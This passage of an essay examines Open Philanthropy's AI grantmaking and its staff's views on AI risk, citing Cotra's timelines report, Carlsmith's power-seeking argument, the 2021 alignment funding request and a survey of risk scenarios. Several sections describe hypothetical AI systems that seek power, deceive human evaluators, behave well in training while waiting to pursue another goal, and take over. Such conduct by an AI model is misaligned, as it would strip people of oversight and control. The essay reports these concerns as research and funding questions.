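Muehlhauser had attributed the swings in governance spending to staff time and, above all, to the available opportunities. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (July 2021), he added that the funder had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good governance grants to spend as quickly as it wanted. A funder in that position may suddenly spend a lot when a suitable group appears, even if its priorities have not changed for years.

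Part of the trouble was a shortage of people who shared the programme's longtermist aims, which gave great weight to the very long-run future. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists. He started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists, 40% of whom put the long-term future first in a 2019 survey, which gives 2,600. Far fewer had the skills for AI governance, so the "vast majority" of his governance grantmaking supported people who, as far as he knew, had no sympathy with longtermism and might never have heard of it.

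He also often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would help. He wrote in Open Philanthropy's 2020 post that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might speed up economic growth and so make politics less of a zero-sum contest, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

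This "sign uncertainty" halved the expected value of the grant in his example. If a funder requires a minimum benefit per dollar, the uncertainty can put a grant below that minimum even though its chance of success is unchanged. A harmful grant loses the funder's money, as a failed one does, and also cancels out some of the good that other grants do.

CSET was one way round this problem, because a centre can inform officials and train advisers without first committing to tighter or looser regulation. In their 2025 account of the early years, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that because the funder did not yet know which policies to support, it concentrated on academic research, talent and institutions that could investigate possible policies.

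Founding a think tank also costs far more than training researchers. Each fellow in the 2020 class of the Open Phil AI Fellowship cost $230,000 on average over five years, so CSET's launch grant would have paid for almost 240 fellows. Open Philanthropy rejected nearly all fellowship applicants, evidently not for lack of money. But it could have founded a large technical institute, as it did in 2026 when it gave $160 million to Resolution, so the cost of institutions explains only part of the gap. It is unclear whether anyone was ready to lead such an institute in 2019.

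Staff later described a different limit, a lack of people to assess technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who makes such grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that this had held back technical funding too much over the previous year or two. He added that when his colleagues looked for projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

This explanation fits 2019 to 2021 poorly. Open Philanthropy had more staff time for technical grants from 2015 to 2021 than in 2022 and 2023, yet gave away less each year, according to *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who then led the technical programme, estimated technical giving in 2022 at about $25 million, while the tally averages $17 million a year for 2019 to 2021. The technical grants on the 2022 list total $45 million, more than her estimate, probably because other teams made some of those grants.

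Staffing may help to explain the timing of the technical grants. Dewey led the programme at first, and Olsson had joined by about 2019. By 2020 or 2021, Beckstead was managing both of them and half of Asya Bergal's time. The number of technical grants then rose from eight in 2020 to 25 in 2021. Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left their posts in 2021, after which Karnofsky handled the larger grants and Bergal the smaller ones. Dewey remained interested in alignment, and Open Philanthropy later gave him another $175,000 for his own work on it.

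### What the staff wrote about misalignment

The staff's longer writings from these years are better evidence of their beliefs than the grant pages. In September 2020 Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines*, which estimated when transformative AI might arrive. It did not assess which risk was worst, but its conclusion affected how the funder would spend money on all of them.

Cotra explained the method in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), an interview from the following May. She began with an estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to be about ten times larger. She then used trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation training such a model would take, and when falling prices, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make that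 affordable. Her median date was about 2050, but it was very uncertain because the estimates of training computation covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

Open Philanthropy's plans depended most on whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. Cotra said that if it could, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI risk and could be more specific, because it would have a good chance of knowing which institutions and methods would matter. If transformative AI were at least 30 years away, slower and broader work, such as education for high-school students, would become more attractive. Cotra thought the early date plausible, which was a reason to support existing machine learning researchers and doctoral students, as well as institutions that could advise governments soon.

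When she was interviewed, she was spending about two-thirds of her time looking for technical safety projects that hundreds of people could work on. One idea was to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. For example, people with no legal training might try to get a language model to give them the most honest and useful legal advice it could.

Cotra also wanted "fire alarms", measurements that developers would use to decide when to pause a project. A possible trigger was a model's ability to understand its own training or to contribute to AI research. Deciding on triggers was a research problem, but getting companies to respect them would take persuasion and coordination. A grant for that work would probably count as governance, although Cotra was worried about a model powerful enough to cause human extinction.

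Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith dealt with misalignment directly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six claims about the world by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
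3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith judged the probability of each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. This can produce a small number even when each claim is fairly likely, since six claims at 60% each give just under 5%. His own result was also about 5%, which he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%, so his worry about misalignment was growing just after the period when it had supposedly declined.

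He also responded to the idea that arguments for AI risk had "shifted" or "drifted", which he attributed to Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo. He saw this in places, but for him and various people he knew, the basic argument had stayed much the same: advanced AI agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong, they might have reasons to take power from people. He did not think that argument required a sudden jump in capabilities.

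In October 2021, Beckstead and Bergal described a similar fear when they issued Open Philanthropy's request for alignment proposals. They worried that systems more capable than people would acquire bad objectives and pursue power, leaving humans with little or no influence over the future. They expected human evaluators to be a weak point, because a system's behaviour might be too complicated for people to judge, or the system might deceive them. Even a system that behaved well throughout training might pursue a different objective in new circumstances, either because it had learned the wrong one or because it had been waiting for the chance.

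The request invited work in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, understanding the inner workings of neural networks, and making AI truthful. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021) records that Cotra helped write the section on feedback and that Steinhardt, whose group already had a grant, helped with the one on measurement. The resulting awards included projects at Princeton, Stanford and New York University. Their total is $15.7 million in one version of Open Philanthropy's page and $14.5 million in another, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Either amount is more than the total for all technical grants in 2020.

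None of these documents was official policy. Cotra's report included a notice that it did not represent the funder's institutional view. Carlsmith wrote *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* for the funder's "Worldview Investigations" project but described its views as his own. The request included a warning that its section on risk might reflect only the views of Beckstead and Bergal. People who choose to work on alignment are also likely to believe in it, so the views of Muehlhauser, who led the governance side, are a useful check.

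In his July 2021 post, Muehlhauser named "particular lines of AI alignment research" among the few goals that he and his colleagues considered clearly worth pursuing through governance grants. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing strategy with experienced people in AI governance, and they still disagreed about the most likely paths to catastrophe and about whether something like existing methods could reliably align an AI more capable than people. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, possibly because more people had joined the discussion. He did not describe a move towards any one view.

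### A survey of researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) measured this disagreement in August 2020 without relying on grants. The researchers wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at organisations such as CHAI, MIRI, CSET and Open Philanthropy, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability that it had happened in each of these ways, or in some other way.

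| Scenario | What happens | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and people lose control of them | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence | Misalignment |
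| War | Advances in AI lead to or worsen a war between people | Mainly structural |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Misuse |

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for other scenarios. When Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's own estimates, the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. Comparing only the separate medians can make misalignment look minor, because the median of a total can be higher than the sum of the medians. For example, if three people each give 70% to a different misalignment scenario and 10% to each of the other two, every scenario has a median of 10%, although all three put the total for misalignment at 90%.

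One result does support a change of belief. Most respondents (69%) had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. But this is only one of three accounts of misalignment, and they may have moved towards the other two. Clarke and colleagues suggested that respondents might have come to expect some other catastrophe first, without rejecting the idea of a sudden jump in capabilities. The published summary has no matching figures for the other scenarios, so it doesn't show whether estimates for misalignment fell overall.

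The survey asked respondents to assume that a catastrophe had already happened, so their answers also don't show how worried they were. A researcher who had come to think every danger half as likely would have given the same answers. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The scenarios could also overlap, since a misaligned military system might start a war. One of the survey's authors advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

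### The case for a shift

The grants to CSET, which totaled $102 million, are still hard to explain if Open Philanthropy cared only about misalignment. Open Philanthropy made CSET its largest AI grantee of the period and gave it another $46.9 million in 2021. By then the staff could read what CSET published, most of which was about the workforce, chips and China. They could have restricted the new money to work on catastrophic accidents, but they gave it as general support. Matheny had left before CSET announced the larger increase, so his reputation cannot fully account for the renewal.

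But Open Philanthropy had never cared only about misalignment, and renewing a successful project takes less of a change of mind than starting one. By 2021 CSET was an established centre that would eventually have had to shrink without new money. Open Philanthropy also did not reduce its funding for technical work to pay for the CSET renewal. In the same year it renewed its support for CHAI and helped to establish Redwood.

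Muehlhauser's post also gives a reason to fund CSET that applies to all three kinds of risk. He expected a "crunch time", a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years in which people would make the most important decisions about transformative AI. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Many of the decisions would fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other countries, and to leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip firms. Officials who understood AI would be useful whether the danger was a misaligned system, a terrorist or an arms race. He also named CSET's studies of chip supply chains among the research he had found most informative.

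The funding of CSET shows that Open Philanthropy had become willing to make very large bets on advising governments. It may also have become more worried about arms races, which it mentioned when explaining CSET's launch. Both changes are compatible with its fear of misalignment staying the same or growing.

The funder also deliberately chose grantees with different beliefs. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it gave early grantees considerable freedom and supported many who disagreed about the nature of the risks and how to reduce them, which they called "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They wrote this several years after the grants, and a funder may remember a mixed set of decisions as more deliberate than it was. But their account fits what staff wrote at the time about MIRI, whose research they doubted, and about governance grantees who did not share their outlook. If staff were deliberately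 backing competing views, the share of money behind each view does not measure how likely they thought it was to be right.

### One funder and a wider community

Open Philanthropy's decisions mattered across the field. In his early 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander put its wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it had most of the money in AI safety. Its grants are better evidence of where the field's money went than any other funder's.

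The grants do not necessarily show what the effective altruism community believed. Muehlhauser investigated most of the larger governance grants, and at most three full-time staff handled most of the technical ones, while the community had thousands of members. Half of those members could have changed their minds about AI in 2020 without the grants changing. Outside advisers on the Committee for Effective Altruism Support had a say in a few awards, including those to MIRI and Ought, but they too were a small group, and the funder had chosen them.

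Grants can also change a community's priorities instead of reflecting them. CSET offered dozens of jobs in AI policy that had not existed in 2018. Taking one might have made someone more interested in chips and great-power competition, and a later observer could mistake that interest for the reason Open Philanthropy funded CSET.

In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a later forum note, Muehlhauser wrote that he was meeting more and more misconceptions among effective altruists, a group close to Open Philanthropy, about which AI work it supported and why. Clarke and colleagues asked people directly, so their survey is a better guide to opinion than the grants, but it covered only professional researchers, and Open Philanthropy funded many of those researchers' employers. The 2019 survey that Muehlhauser used reached effective altruists more widely, but the figure he took from it, the 40% who put the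 long-term future first, could include people worried about misaligned AI, war or pandemics.
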